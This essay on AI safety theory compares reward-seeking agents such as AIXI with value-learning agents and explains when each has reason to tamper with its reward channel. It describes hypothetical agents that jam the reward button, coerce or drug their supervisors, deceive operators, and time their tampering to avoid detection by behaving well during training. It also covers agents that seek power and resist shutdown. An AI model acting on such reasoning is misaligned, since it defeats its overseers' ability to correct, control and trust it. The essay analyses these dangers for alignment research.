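# Reward-Seeking Agents and Value-Learning Agents: Their Incentives Toward the Reward Channel

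## Reward signals, reward channels and the two kinds of agent

Reinforcement learning trains a machine, called an agent, by scoring its actions. When the agent acts, a person or program gives it a number, called the reward signal, and over many rounds the agent shifts towards actions that bring higher numbers. The reward channel is everything that produces and carries this signal, from a person's judgement to the memory cell where the number arrives.

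Two theoretical agents, one reward-seeking and one value-learning, can learn from the same reward channel. The reward-seeking agent aims to obtain the signal itself, while the value-learning agent uses the signal as information about what people want and aims to achieve that. The two may be impossible to tell apart while humans securely control the channel. Once an agent can alter the channel, the reward-seeking agent has a reason to do so that the value-learning agent, at least in its intended form, lacks.

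### The board and the button

In a hypothetical example, a robot arm writes numbers on a blackboard, and an operator presses a button when the number is prime. The operator's only use for the robot is to get primes on the board. The button is within the arm's reach. Pressing it sends a current down a wire to the robot's computer, where a memory cell then holds 1 instead of 0.

The set-up comes from a 2013 online discussion whose participants disagreed about whether training would make such a robot pursue primes or the button.

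### Learning from reward

The standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), describes the basic cycle in its chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. At each time step the agent receives an observation of its situation and picks an action. One step later it receives a reward, which is a number, and a new observation. For the robot, the observation is a camera image of the board, the action is a movement of the chalk, and the reward is the 0 or 1 in the cell. The robot's only information about the room is its interaction history, the growing record of its actions, observations and rewards.

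The textbook agent pursues total reward over the long run, so the robot may collect more by spending several unrewarded steps checking a number before writing it down. Sutton and Barto also state a "reward hypothesis", that all goals and purposes amount to maximizing "the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal". The word "received" matters because the hypothesis concerns the number that reaches the agent, whatever its origin.

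An expected value is an average weighted by probability. Suppose the robot is 80% sure that 7,919 is prime, and the operator sometimes looks away, pressing for nine out of ten primes and never for anything else. The expected reward for writing 7,919 is then 0.8 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.72.

The robot can arrive at the 80%, and at its view of what the operator rewards, by Bayesian updating, which raises or lowers the probability of each hypothesis according to how well it predicted what happened. Suppose there are twenty rooms, and the robot does not know which one it is in. In ten of them the operator likes primes, in the other ten she likes odd numbers, and every operator fails to press one time in ten when she should. The robot writes 9, and no press comes. That would happen in all ten prime rooms but, on average, in only one of the ten odd-number rooms, so the robot should now think it has a ten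 in eleven chance, or about 91%, of being in a prime room. Writing 7 would not have helped it tell which kind of room it was in, because both kinds of operator press equally often for 7.

How evidence came about matters as much as the evidence itself. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) illustrates this with a fridge. Deciding to look inside should not change a person's belief that there is milk in the fridge, but seeing milk should. Someone who holds a picture of milk in front of their eyes while looking inside will also see milk, but will learn nothing about what is in the fridge.

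Everitt and Hutter (2018) acknowledge in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* that real trained systems are not perfectly Bayesian, but they defend the idealization on the ground that more intelligent agents have an incentive to come closer to it. This is a reason to study the ideal, but a fairly weak reason to use it to predict what a particular neural network will do.

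A utility function assigns each outcome or history a number for how good it is. Total reward received is one utility function, and the count of primes on the board is another. Whatever an agent's utility function measures is its final goal, and an instrumental goal is something the agent has reason to pursue only as a means. Chalk is an instrumental goal for the robot on almost any account of its final goal. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) gives a two-part test for when an event is an instrumental goal for an agent whose final goal is reward. The agent must be able to cause the event, and the event must raise the reward the agent observes. Chalk passes this test, and a loose wire may pass too, since the test doesn't depend on whether the designers approve.

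### The links of the channel

In their 2016 paper, Everitt and Hutter use the example of a chess judge to distinguish the inner reward from the observed reward, which are normally equal. The human judge looks at the position and issues 1 if the agent has won, −1 if it has lost and 0 otherwise. This is the inner reward. The observed reward is the number that reaches the agent. If the agent has altered its sensor so that it always reads 1, the observed reward will be 1 even when the judge issues −1.

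Reward tampering means changing the reward channel so that the signal no longer measures what its designers intended. An agent can do this at any link in the channel, and a change at one link makes everything before it irrelevant.

The chain begins with what the operator wants. Even without interference, this reaches the robot imperfectly, because people do not fully know their own preferences and cannot write down all of those they do know. Tampering at this stage means changing the person. In one of the hypothetical cases that Everitt and Hutter collected in 2018, an agent invents a drug that makes people approve of anything and gives its supervisor unlimited access to it.

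The next link in the chain is the operator's judgment, which depends on what she sees and remembers. The robot could mislead her by hanging a card with a 7 on it between her and the board. In the 2018 report, one hypothetical agent slips flattering stories about itself into its supervisor's news feed, and another plants false memories of good deeds for which it is still owed a reward. The report also includes a real case, in which an agent tasked with grasping an object learned to place its hand so that, to a non-expert, it only looked as if it were holding the object. Tampering this far up the chain is hard to detect because the operator presses sincerely, so comparing her decision with what the robot received shows no discrepancy.

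A robot rewarded through a button can press the button with its own arm or force the operator to press it. Everitt and Hutter describe a household robot whose owner rewards it with a remote control that responds only to his fingerprint and uses an encrypted connection. The robot takes his vinyl records hostage and breaks one each time he gives less than the maximum reward. The owner sees and judges the robot's behavior correctly, and the hardware works, but the reward no longer reflects his judgment because he gives it under threat.

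After the button, the reward signal travels along a wire, which the robot can bridge with a piece of metal without having to fool anyone. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) imagines a house robot that finds out that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and yields the maximum reading. The robot doesn't need a plan to end up doing this, because it can enter the shower by accident the first time and then go back for the high reward.

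The last link is the memory cell. In another scenario from the 2018 report, a program that looks after a computer system notices that one variable in memory correlates perfectly with its own reward. It raises the variable far beyond the normal range, then starts encrypting the system with a secret key so that nobody can lower it. Most people in the field consider this the central case of wireheading, which here means reward tampering by an agent in order to receive more reward. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) traces the word to experiments from the 1950s in which rats with electrodes in their brains' pleasure centres stimulated themselves compulsively instead of seeking food.

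Often a program, rather than a person, judges the agent's behavior. The program's source code and sensors then replace the operator in the reward channel, and the agent could tamper with either. An agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer could write its own update that always gives the maximum reward. A surveillance system that is rewarded for low crime could black out its cameras.

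The textbook model rules all of this out by convention. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* places the computation of reward outside the agent because that computation defines the task, so the agent must not be able to change it arbitrarily. This is a sensible way to set up a mathematical problem, but it also assumes that the hardware protects the reward, which is false once the agent's arm can reach the button. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration built around AIXI, the mathematical ideal of a reward maximizer, gives a simple example. One tile in its grid lets the agent replace every future reward with the largest whole number the program can safely hold, about 10 to the power of 16, which is far more than any amount of honest play on the other tiles can earn.

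### Exploiting a flawed reward

An agent can receive an undeserved reward without tampering with the reward channel. Suppose the operator wants prime numbers but cannot factor numbers in her head, so she presses the button for anything that looks prime. The robot writes 91, which is 7 times 13, and she presses it. The signal matches her judgement, but she was wrong to think that 91 was prime.

In the stock example, as Everitt and colleagues retell it in their 2017 paper, an agent playing a boat-racing game found that it could score highly by circling in a small lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, while losing every race. The game counted those points as programmed. In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter compare this with a bug in some Super Mario environments, where the right sequence of moves inside the game runs arbitrary code. An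 agent could in principle use the bug to redefine the score. They call the boat's behavior reward gaming, the Mario exploit reward tampering, and both reward hacking.

The distinction matters mostly because the two problems need different repairs. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) reproduces an experiment on Atari games in which researchers trained a model to predict what humans would reward, froze it, and trained a fresh agent against it. The agent's reward from the frozen model rose while its actual game score collapsed. A more accurate reward model would, in principle, fix that, but it would not stop an agent from overwriting the reward model's output. Preventing that requires sounder software and hardware, or an agent with no reason to overwrite the output. A flawed reward is also hard to repair because, from outside, exploiting a loophole can look much like finding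 a brilliant, unexpected solution.

The border between gaming and tampering is less clear than the two game examples suggest, and different papers draw it in different places. In 2017, Everitt and colleagues grouped the boat, the shower and deliberate hijacking together as "reward corruption". In 2021, Everitt and colleagues excluded gaming from tampering, but classed feeding false input to the program that computes reward as a kind of gaming. They are right to be uneasy about the distinction, because a camera shows whatever is in front of it. A robot that tapes a picture over the lens leaves the camera physically intact, and so does a robot that turns its head, which everybody allows. The two cases differ in whether the camera is being used under conditions in which the designers meant its image to represent the room. Tampering therefore depends on the designers' intentions as well as on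 physics, and an engineer cannot identify it from the wiring diagram alone.

The board example has the same kind of borderline case. Writing 91 exploits the operator's weak arithmetic, and using the card with a 7 on it tampers with what she sees. Writing a 1 so sloppily that she reads it as a 7 could count as either.

### What each agent would do with the button

A reward-seeking agent ranks possible futures by the reward signal it would receive in each. A value-learning agent is uncertain which utility function is correct. It treats its observations, including the reward signal, as evidence about which one is, and ranks possible futures by expected utility.

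AIXI is the formal model of a reward-seeking agent. Daniel Dewey proposed the value-learning agent in 2011, and Everitt and Hutter present it as a compromise between the reward-seeking agent and a third design, the utility agent, whose designers write its utility function in advance. A utility agent ranks states of the world and ignores the reward signal, so it gains nothing by faking one. Everitt and Hutter illustrate the difference with the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which gives its user the most pleasant delusions but makes the user useless to the real world. A reward maximizer would enter the machine and a utility agent would not. But the utility function is hard to write. Primality can be defined in a few lines of code, but "the number on the board" has to refer to something inside the robot's own representation of the room, which its designers may be unable to read.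 For a goal like making people happy, nobody knows how to code even the definition. A value learner can still be trained with a convenient reward button, and it is supposed to be as indifferent to fake rewards as a utility agent is.

When the arm can reach only the board, both robots end up writing primes. The reward-seeker does so because writing primes gets the button pressed, and the value learner does so because it has learned from the presses that the operator wants primes. If the arm can also reach the button, the reward-seeker has a reason to press it, since writing 7,919 is worth 0.72 and pressing the button is worth very nearly 1 at every step from then on. The operator's opinion matters to the reward-seeker only if she can stop it.

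A value learner gains nothing by pressing the same button itself, provided that it distinguishes a press it caused from one the operator chose. Its own press would put a 1 in the cell in both the prime rooms and the odd-number rooms, so the 1 would not help it tell which kind of room it is in. The press would not put a prime on the board either. A value learner that treats every 1 in the cell as the operator's verdict does not have this protection.

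## Why an agent that maximizes reward has reason to tamper

AIXI, the formal model of a reward-seeking agent, has a one-line decision rule with no terms for operators or buttons. A robot that followed this rule would still seize the button under some conditions and keep writing primes under others, and simple arithmetic determines which.

### AIXI's decision rule

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives the simplest version of the rule:

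$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1..a_m)=o_1r_1..o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The letters *a*, *o* and *r* stand for an action, an observation and a reward. The current time step is *k*, and the agent's last time step is *m*. The formula is easiest to read from the right.

Each *q* is a program that takes the agent's actions as input and outputs the agent's observations and rewards, and *U* is the universal computer that runs it. Each program is a hypothesis about the world. One might simulate a room whose operator presses for primes, and another might simulate a room whose operator presses for odd numbers. AIXI keeps only the programs that reproduce its whole history. If the simulated operators never make mistakes, a 9 that gets no press rules out the odd-number program. The sum also covers operators who do make mistakes, because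 a random world is a mixture of deterministic ones, which the sum already includes.

AIXI gives each surviving program a weight of 2 to the power of minus ℓ(*q*), where ℓ(*q*) is the program's length in bits, so every extra bit halves the weight. Suppose a program for the prime room takes 100 bits, and a program for a room whose operator likes primes until Tuesday and squares from then on takes 110. On Monday both fit the evidence equally well, but the longer one gets 1/1,024 of the shorter one's weight.

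The square bracket adds up the rewards from the current step to the last. To its left, maximizing and averaging alternate in the order events would happen. The agent picks the best action at each of its turns and averages over what the world might send back. AIXI plans this way to the end of its lifetime.

For tampering, the most important feature of the formula is that the reward is part of the output of *q*, along with the observation. A program that simulates the operator pressing the button outputs a 1, and so does a program that simulates a strip of metal across the wire, and the bracket counts both. Other utility functions can take the agent's own actions into account. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes this as the main advantage of those functions, since it can keep an agent from manipulating its signal.

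Nobody can build AIXI because it is uncomputable, which Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, calls its major drawback. It serves instead as an upper limit on average performance. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, explain that no other agent has a higher expected reward when averaged over all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones, although another agent may beat AIXI in a particular environment. Shane Legg and Hutter based a measure of machine intelligence on the same average. An agent that passed up a chance to gain reward by tampering would score lower on this measure, so greater intelligence in this sense does not protect against tampering.

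### The premises of the argument

The argument that such an agent tampers has four premises:

1. The reward signal is the agent's only criterion for choosing between futures.
2. Some action within its reach would raise the signal above what honest work brings.
3. The agent can predict this.
4. The extra reward outweighs the cost of the action and the risk that somebody stops it.

If all four hold, the agent tampers, even if it has no malice and fully understands what its designers wanted.

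That reward is the only criterion is true of AIXI by definition. Some researchers deny that it is true of trained systems.

Whether the robot can take an action that raises the signal depends on how the room is set up. Bolting the robot down out of reach of the button stops it from jamming the button, but it might still coerce the operator, a danger that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) also raises. Tampering must also offer more reward than honest work does. If the operator pressed the button at every step no matter what the robot wrote, jamming the button would only protect the robot's reward in case she changed her mind.

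The premise about prediction is less demanding than it looks. AIXI starts out knowing nothing about buttons, and after the operator has pressed the button a thousand times, its history still fits both programs in which the reward depends on the operator's approval and programs in which the reward is whatever number is in the cell. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes such a pair, with a keyboard in Oxford in place of the button, and argues that an ordinary Bayesian agent would benefit from an experiment to test which is correct.

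A robot with 100 steps left can calculate whether to try the button. Suppose that each success earns a reward of 1, that honest work succeeds 70% of the time, and that the operator would not mind one odd movement of the arm. Honest work then has an expected reward of 70. Trying the button takes one step, after which the robot collects 99 if the trick works and otherwise goes back to writing primes for an expected 69.3. Trying the button has the higher expected reward if the trick has more than about a 2.4% chance of working by the robot's estimate, so an agent may have reason to try it even when it thinks the trick is unlikely to work.

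### When tampering pays

Now suppose the robot knows that jamming the button works, but the operator might notice and object. The robot has ten steps left, and each step of honest work earns a press with probability 0.7, for an expected total of 7. Jamming takes one step, after which the cell reads 1 for the other nine. If the operator notices, which happens with probability *p*, the robot gets nothing. Jamming therefore has an expected total of 9(1 − *p*), which exceeds 7 when *p* is below 2/9, or about 22%.

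A more skilled robot, which succeeds 95% of the time, earns 9.5 honestly. That is more than the 9 it would get from an unnoticed jam, so it keeps writing primes. With a hundred steps left, the same robot would earn 95 honestly and 99 from an unnoticed jam, so it tampers if *p* is below 4/99, or about 4%.

| Steps left | Success rate of honest work | Honest total | Total from an unnoticed jam | Jamming pays if the chance of detection is below |
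|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7 | 7 | 9 | 22% |
| 10 | 0.95 | 9.5 | 9 | (never pays) |
| 100 | 0.7 | 70 | 99 | 29% |
| 100 | 0.95 | 95 | 99 | 4% |

The jam always takes one step, and its benefit grows with every step that follows. For the skilled robot, an undetectable jam earns as much reward as honest work over twenty steps, and more over a longer run. Over a very long life, the highest chance of detection at which jamming is still worthwhile approaches the failure rate of honest work, which is 5% for this robot and 30% for the clumsier one. The skilled robot would not jam in a ten-step trial, and observers would learn nothing from it about what the robot would do in a hundred steps.

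These figures assume a severe penalty. If the operator notices the jam but only repairs the button and lets the robot get back to work, a failed attempt in the ten-step case with the clumsier robot still brings 6.3 instead of nothing. Jamming then has the higher expected reward unless she is more than about 74% likely to notice. The size of the signal also matters. If the memory cell accepted numbers as large as 10^16, as in *AIXIjs*, a one-in-a-trillion chance of success would have a higher expected reward than a lifetime of producing primes.

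The robot can also choose when to jam. Suppose the skilled robot has a hundred steps left, and the operator has a 10% chance of noticing a jam while she is in the room but only a 1% chance after she goes home, twenty steps from now. Jamming at once gives an expected reward of 89.1, which is less than the 95 from honest work. Working honestly for twenty steps and then jamming gives about 97.2. The best plan therefore begins with good behavior that an observer could not distinguish from that of a robot with no plan to jam. *Embedded Agency* (2019) makes the same point about AIXI: the system may behave as intended throughout training while planning to take control after deployment. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests that a takeover could bring so much more reward than work that the agent would pursue ordinary reward only to avoid suspicion.

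In 2012, Hutter imagined a humanoid robot with an AIXI brain, whose reward combined its own condition, such as its battery level, with a teacher's judgments. He thought the robot would likely not take drugs, meaning hack its reward system, because doing so would kill it and leave its long-term reward small. But he referred readers to a paper by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau that suggests otherwise. The behaviors he considered also included manipulating or threatening the teacher to get more reward.

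AIXI's calculations can account for death. Some programs stop producing output, so the probabilities that AIXI assigns to its next percept can add up to less than 1. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) interprets the missing probability as AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying, and proves that for an agent of this kind, dying is equivalent to entering a state with zero reward forever.

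Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give an example of how a risk of death can deter an agent from seeking a larger reward. One action always gives a reward of 1, and another gives 2 but ends the agent's life half the time. Reward at each step counts half as much as reward at the step before. Always choosing the safe action has a value of 1, and always choosing the dangerous one has a value of 2/3, so the agent chooses the safe action. However, they know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death.

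Whether the threat of shutdown deters the robot depends on where the operator sets zero on the reward scale. If she gives 0 for a prime and −1 for anything else, a robot that she switches off gets the same total reward as one that never makes a mistake, so the threat doesn't deter it.

### The delusion box

Hutter referred his readers to *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011), which studies a pure form of tampering. In its setup, a "delusion box" sits between the agent and the rest of the world, and all of the agent's incoming data passes through it. The box initially passes the data on unchanged. At each step, the agent acts on the world and also chooses a program for the box, which can replace any part of the data.

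A reward-seeking agent programs the box to show a reward of 1 at every step. Ring and Orseau calculate how probable the agent must think the box is for this to be certain. Let *P* be the probability the agent assigns to the box's existence, and r̄ the reward it expects per step if the box exists and the agent leaves it alone. Using the box is worth more than *P*, since the agent gets 1 if the box is real. Leaving it alone is worth less than *P*r̄ + (1 − *P*), since the agent cannot earn more than 1 if there is no box. Using the box is therefore better once *P* is above 1/(2 − r̄), which is about 77% at r̄ = 0.7 and about 95% at r̄ = 0.95. These thresholds are conservative because the calculation assumes that an agent that tries to use the box gets no reward if the box doesn't exist. The robot that could try the button once and return to work needed a probability of only 2.4%.

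Ring and Orseau compare this agent with three others:

- A goal-seeking agent gets its utility when its observations show that it has reached a certain goal, and the sooner the better. It programs the box to display the shortest sequence of observations that counts as success.
- A prediction-seeking agent gets utility for each correct prediction of its next input. It feeds itself a sequence that it can easily predict.
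- A knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many hypotheses about the world as it can. It avoids constant use of the box, because data that it wrote itself cannot tell it anything about the world outside.

The goal-seeking agent has a reason to fake its observations because its goal refers only to them, so a convincing picture of a prime is as good to it as a prime. This does not refute the claim that a utility agent has no reason to fake anything, because the utility agent that Everitt and Hutter describe ranks states of the world, which a picture does not change. Dropping the reward signal is not enough to remove the incentive if the replacement also arrives through the sensors.

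Ring and Orseau present their results as "statements" with "arguments" rather than as theorems, though they supply proofs where they can. The result for the reward-seeking agent is a short derivation that assumes the agent has already explored enough to become confident that the box exists. The result for the knowledge-seeking agent concerns a version that knows the true environment from the beginning. They expect a learning version to act similarly, but they don't prove it.

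In the second half of the paper, the agent can die because its code is now stored in the world, which can read and overwrite it. An outside computer still executes the code. Ring and Orseau introduce a survival agent, whose utility is 1 as long as its code is the same as at the start and 0 otherwise. They argue that an optimal reward-seeking agent with a delusion box acts exactly like the survival agent, because it permanently sets the box to 1 and its reward then stays at 1 for exactly as long as its code is unaltered.

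This equivalence holds under special conditions, where the code can only be the original or a "simpleton" that repeats one action and sets the box to 0, and the agent can still receive true information about the world alongside its fake reward. Ring and Orseau think it is reasonable to expect something similar from real reward-seeking agents, but have not proved it.

The condition about true information bears on Hutter's doubt. A reward-seeking agent needs to falsify only one number, its reward, and can leave the camera image alone. As Ring and Orseau observe, it also keeps its capacity to reason, unlike a human on drugs. The robot with the jammed button can therefore still see that its battery is running low, and it has good reason to recharge.

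### What AIXI can represent about itself

In the first half of Ring and Orseau's paper, nothing can modify the agent's own code. AIXI has the same protection by definition, which makes it an odd model for a robot whose mind runs on a computer in its environment. Genewein and colleagues explain that every hypothesis AIXI considers is a computable program, and because AIXI is not computable, none of its hypotheses can contain AIXI. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare AIXI to a person playing a video game. The player sees the screen and presses buttons, but nothing in the game can change how he chooses his moves.

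AIXI can nonetheless represent the whole reward channel. The operator, the button, the wire and the memory cell all come before the percept, so an ordinary program can simulate them, including what happens when an arm lays metal across the wire. The difficulty is representing the agent's own computation, which comes after the memory cell. AIXI's formula includes a maximization at every later step, whatever the agent did earlier. Even if the robot drives a nail through its processor, the formula treats it as choosing the best action on the next step. Some programs do predict zero reward after the nail, but a robot that has never damaged its processor has little direct evidence for them.

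This flaw makes AIXI prone to accidents, but it still has reason to tamper, because bridging a wire requires only a correct model of the wire. The flaw could even make tampering more dangerous for everyone, including the agent. In a real computer, the memory cell that holds the reward may sit next to the cells that hold the agent's program, and AIXI would foresee the effects of changing the reward but not of changing its program.

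An agent that can represent its own program may consider rewriting its goal. Everitt, Filan and their co-authors imagine a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in its text interface and sends a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. They conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent foresees the consequences of a modification and judges them by its current utility function. A chess player that met this condition would not make the change, because its altered successor would have no reason to win. But the condition protects whatever goal the agent has, so a reward-seeking agent that met it would keep seeking reward and would still tamper with its reward channel.

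Researchers have tried several ways of putting AIXI inside its world. Wyeth and Hutter analyze the most direct one, "joint AIXI", which predicts its own actions the same way it predicts its percepts. They prove that this method can fail even in a world that merely copies each action back as the next percept, because for certain sequences of actions, joint AIXI never becomes permanently confident that the next percept will be a copy. The proof assumes that an adversary picks the actions, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence itself. Rescaling its probabilities so that they add up to 1 fixes the failure in every deterministic computable world, but the problem remains open for worlds with chance in them.

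They think more highly of reflective AIXI, whose hypotheses include machines that can consult a special idealized oracle. This puts the agent itself in the class of worlds it considers possible. But it still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would treat improvements to itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) builds on this line of work with agents that form beliefs about whole universes, including themselves, and predict their own actions as well as their percepts. Its main results concern cooperation between similar agents.

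None of these repairs changes what the agent is trying to maximize. A reward-seeking agent with an accurate model of its own hardware would be less likely to damage its processor while trying to reach its reward channel, and better able to judge whether the operator could switch it off.

### After the agent controls the signal

Suppose the robot has succeeded and the cell reads 1, the maximum reward, at every step. Daniel Dewey, who proposed the value learner, claimed that such an agent would keep acquiring resources to protect its reward. His claim follows in part from AIXI's formula, because the bracket adds up future rewards and the operator may come back and free the button. If a million steps remain, a one in a thousand chance that she frees the button for good soon after the robot jams it lowers the robot's expected total reward by almost 1,000. The robot loses very little reward by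 taking precautions, because the jammed button keeps producing reward while the arm is free for other work.

Several later papers reach similar conclusions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that the possibility of future tampering is enough to give an agent reason to preserve itself and deceive humans, since it has to survive until it can tamper and then keep humans from stopping it. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* considers it plausible that stable wireheading would require control over all existing infrastructure. In their paper on utility functions, Wyeth and Hutter say that AIXI would arguably seek power at its creators' expense whatever form of reward they chose, citing an argument from a 2022 paper by Cohen, Hutter and Osborne.

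In the 2013 discussion where the blackboard robot was introduced, one participant replied that the agent had no need to harm anyone. It could build a spaceship, load the button and a large battery, and leave for empty space, where nobody would bother to follow. It might lose the button in a fight with humans, and it had no use for anything else on Earth. Others answered that people who had built one such machine could build another, which might attack the first. They added that no amount of energy would be enough, since more would always keep the reward coming for longer.

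The disagreement depends on whether the robot is more likely to lose the button by leaving or by fighting, which the formula leaves open. The robot leaves if leaving carries a 1% chance of losing the button and fighting a 3% chance, and it fights if those numbers are reversed. Ring and Orseau list hiding, eliminating threats and negotiating as ways for their goal-seeking agent to reach a safe state, without ranking them. The spaceship example therefore shows that seizing the button need not end in an attack on people, but it gives little reason to feel safe. The robot would have to get materials, fuel and freedom to depart from the humans it is about to leave, and it would spare them only while that remained its safest course.

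The agent's behavior also depends heavily on how much weight it gives the distant future. In Wyeth and Hutter's example, each step counts half as much as the one before, so all rewards after the twentieth step together make up about a millionth of the total. Such an agent would gain almost nothing from a fortress that takes twenty steps to build. It would hold down the button, and would deal with the operator only if she were already at the door. Dewey's claim and the spaceship example both require an agent with a long horizon.

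A participant in the same discussion suggested that the agent might lose interest in the future. If it could tamper with the mechanism that processes its rewards, it might obtain the equivalent of an eternity of reward in an instant and then have no use for more time. AIXI could not aim at this, because its formula adds up the rewards and no program *q* contains that addition. A physical machine might be able to change its own tally. But if it judged the change by its present criterion, the rewards it would go on to receive, a larger tally would bring it no additional reward, and it would still have reason to guard the button.

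## Why a value learner has reason to keep the signal honest

A value learner has reason to leave the button alone while it still needs the operator's presses to learn what she wants, because a jammed button gives the same reading whatever she thinks. This holds even if it knows as well as AIXI does how to jam the button. Dewey (2011) arrived at this agent in *Learning What to Value* by changing AIXI's decision rule twice.

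### From summed reward to a pool of utility functions

Let *h* stand for a complete history, including the agent's own actions, and let *P*(*h* | *a*) be the probability the agent gives to *h* if it now takes action *a*. AIXI picks the action that maximizes

$$\sum_h P(h\mid a)\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]$$

and plans its later actions in the same way. Dewey's first change puts a utility function *U*, which the designers write in advance, in place of the summed reward:

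$$\sum_h P(h\mid a)\,U(h)$$

This does not yet remove the incentive to tamper, because *U* could be total reward. But a history includes the agent's actions, so *U* can also give one value to a history in which the robot wrote 7 and then received a 1, and a different value to a history in which it laid metal across the wire and then received a 1.

An agent with a fixed *U* also has reason not to rewrite it, because it judges the change by its current *U*, like the chess player that found a bug in its interface. Suppose *U* counts the primes a robot writes, and the robot has ten steps left with a 70% chance of writing a prime at each step. Leaving *U* alone is then worth 7. Replacing it with a function that returns a million for every history is worth 0, because the altered robot would have no reason to write primes.

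In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) proves a general version of this. An agent that changes its policy only for a strict improvement will never change it if its discount rate is constant and the environment cannot read or write its program. The second condition is a strong assumption for a robot, whose program is stored on hardware that is part of the environment.

Somebody still has to write *U*, and Dewey's second change is meant to make that easier. The designers supply a pool of candidate functions and a rule for judging from the history how likely each one is to be correct:

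$$\sum_h P(h\mid a)\sum_U P(U\mid h)\,U(h)$$

An online post, *Value learners & wireheading*, illustrates the idea with a drone delivering a sandwich. The drone can fly to the customer's home or workplace and should prefer whichever one the customer is at, so its preference should change when it learns where the customer is. The blackboard robot's pool might contain "count the primes" and "count the squares", and the operator's presses would shift probability between them.

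Under this rule, the agent scores each possible future using the beliefs it would have at the end of it. Finding out what the operator wants is therefore valuable, because if the robot learns that she wants squares, it can write squares and count them as successes. The rule also depends heavily on *P*(*U* | *h*), which the designers have to specify. Some specifications let the agent shift these beliefs on purpose, although Dewey claimed that it could not.

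The inner sum is a function of the history, so a value learner is formally an agent with one very complicated utility function. In December 2025, Wyeth and Hutter rigorously defined AIXI for any continuous utility function. They keep AIXI's mixture of computable environments but let the designer choose the utility function, including the value it assigns to a history that ends early. Continuity means, roughly, that a long enough opening stretch of a history nearly determines its utility.

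Without this condition there may be no best policy. In their example, an agent can take an action once and receives 1 − 1/*t* if it acts at step *t*. Acting at step 10 brings 0.9 and acting at step 100 brings 0.99, so waiting one more step is always better, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing.

One motivation for this work is that alignment researchers may want a utility function that users can specify. The theorem shows that an agent with such a utility function is well defined, but it doesn't identify a utility function that would be safe.

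### Utilities over a model of the world

Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent used the delusion box despite having a fixed utility function, because that function depends only on the agent's observations. It doesn't use a record of the agent's actions, which would show that the agent had faked those observations.

Hibbard proposed computing utility in two stages. The agent first infers a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then applies the utility function to the state of the model. Hibbard compares this with his concern for his dogs. He cannot see them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he would avoid anything that stopped him from knowing how they were. When he watches a film, he sees false images, but he uses them to update his picture of a make-believe world, not his picture of the kitchen.

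In symbols, the agent picks the model *q*₀ that best combines a high prior probability ρ(*q*) with a good fit to the history, and then averages over what may have happened inside that model:

$$q_0=\arg\max_q P(h\mid q)\,\rho(q),\qquad u(h)=\sum_z P(z\mid h,q_0)\,u_{q_0}(h,z)$$

Each *z* is a possible history of the model's internal states. For the blackboard robot, *z* would include the number actually on the board at each step, whatever the camera showed. If the robot taped a picture of a prime over its lens, its model would include the tape, and the robot would have to guess the number on the board.

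In one of Hibbard's two examples, the agent's sensor directly reads a variable that is either true or false. The environment picks a new value at random only every fourth step. The agent scores 1 whenever its last action correctly predicted the variable, and it can overwrite its sensor reading at any time. An agent that leaves the sensor alone can predict three steps out of four and has to guess the other, for an average of (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. An agent that keeps overwriting the reading has to guess every time and averages 0.5. In his other example, the agent has to infer a variable it never sees directly, in a world that departs from its regular cycle 1% of the time. It has reason to keep watching because any departure would make its earlier inferences unreliable.

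The agent in these examples keeps its sensors accurate because it needs the information they provide. Hibbard acknowledges that in a deterministic world this reason disappears once the agent has an accurate model, since it can predict everything without observing it. He offers his examples as demonstrations, not as a proof about a broad class of agents.

The designers also have to describe what they care about before the agent has learned its model. Hibbard suggests descriptions such as "John Smith is healthy", which the agent would later match to something in its model. If it finds no match, it may fail or have to keep searching. A value learner faces this problem for every candidate in its pool.

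### The signal as a report

In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell distinguishes the actual reward from the reward signal, which only indicates how much reward the agent is accumulating. An agent that makes this distinction only loses information by taking over the signal, just as a driver trying to reach the next town gains nothing by gluing the fuel gauge at full.

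*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) considers a broad class of decision problems in which one action permanently replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice the highest ordinary reward, and another shuts the agent down, giving it zero reward forever. It concludes that if an agent maximizes the discounted sum of a single reward function, no choice of that function can meet all five standard criteria for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction and shutdown) across all these problems. Such an agent has an incentive to rewire the signal because doing so changes the rewards it adds up, whereas for Russell's agent it would change only the report of the reward.

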